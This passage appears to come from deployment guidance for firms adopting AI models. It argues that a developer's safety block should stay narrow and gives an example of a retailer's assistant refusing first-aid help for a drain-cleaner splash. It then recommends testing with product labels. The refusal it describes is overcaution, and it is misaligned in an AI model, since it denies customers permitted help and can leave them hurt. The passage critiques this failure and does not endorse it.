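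The block should still be as narrow as the deployer can make it. A customer might paste the warning label from a bottle of drain cleaner into the retailer's assistant and ask what to do about a splash on the skin. If the block covered all of chemistry, the assistant would refuse to answer, and the customer could be hurt. Before the firm adopts a model that a developer has made safe in this way, staff should test it with a few dozen product labels and manuals. They should repeat the test whenever the developer strengthens the block, and check that the model still reads out a delivery address correctly.
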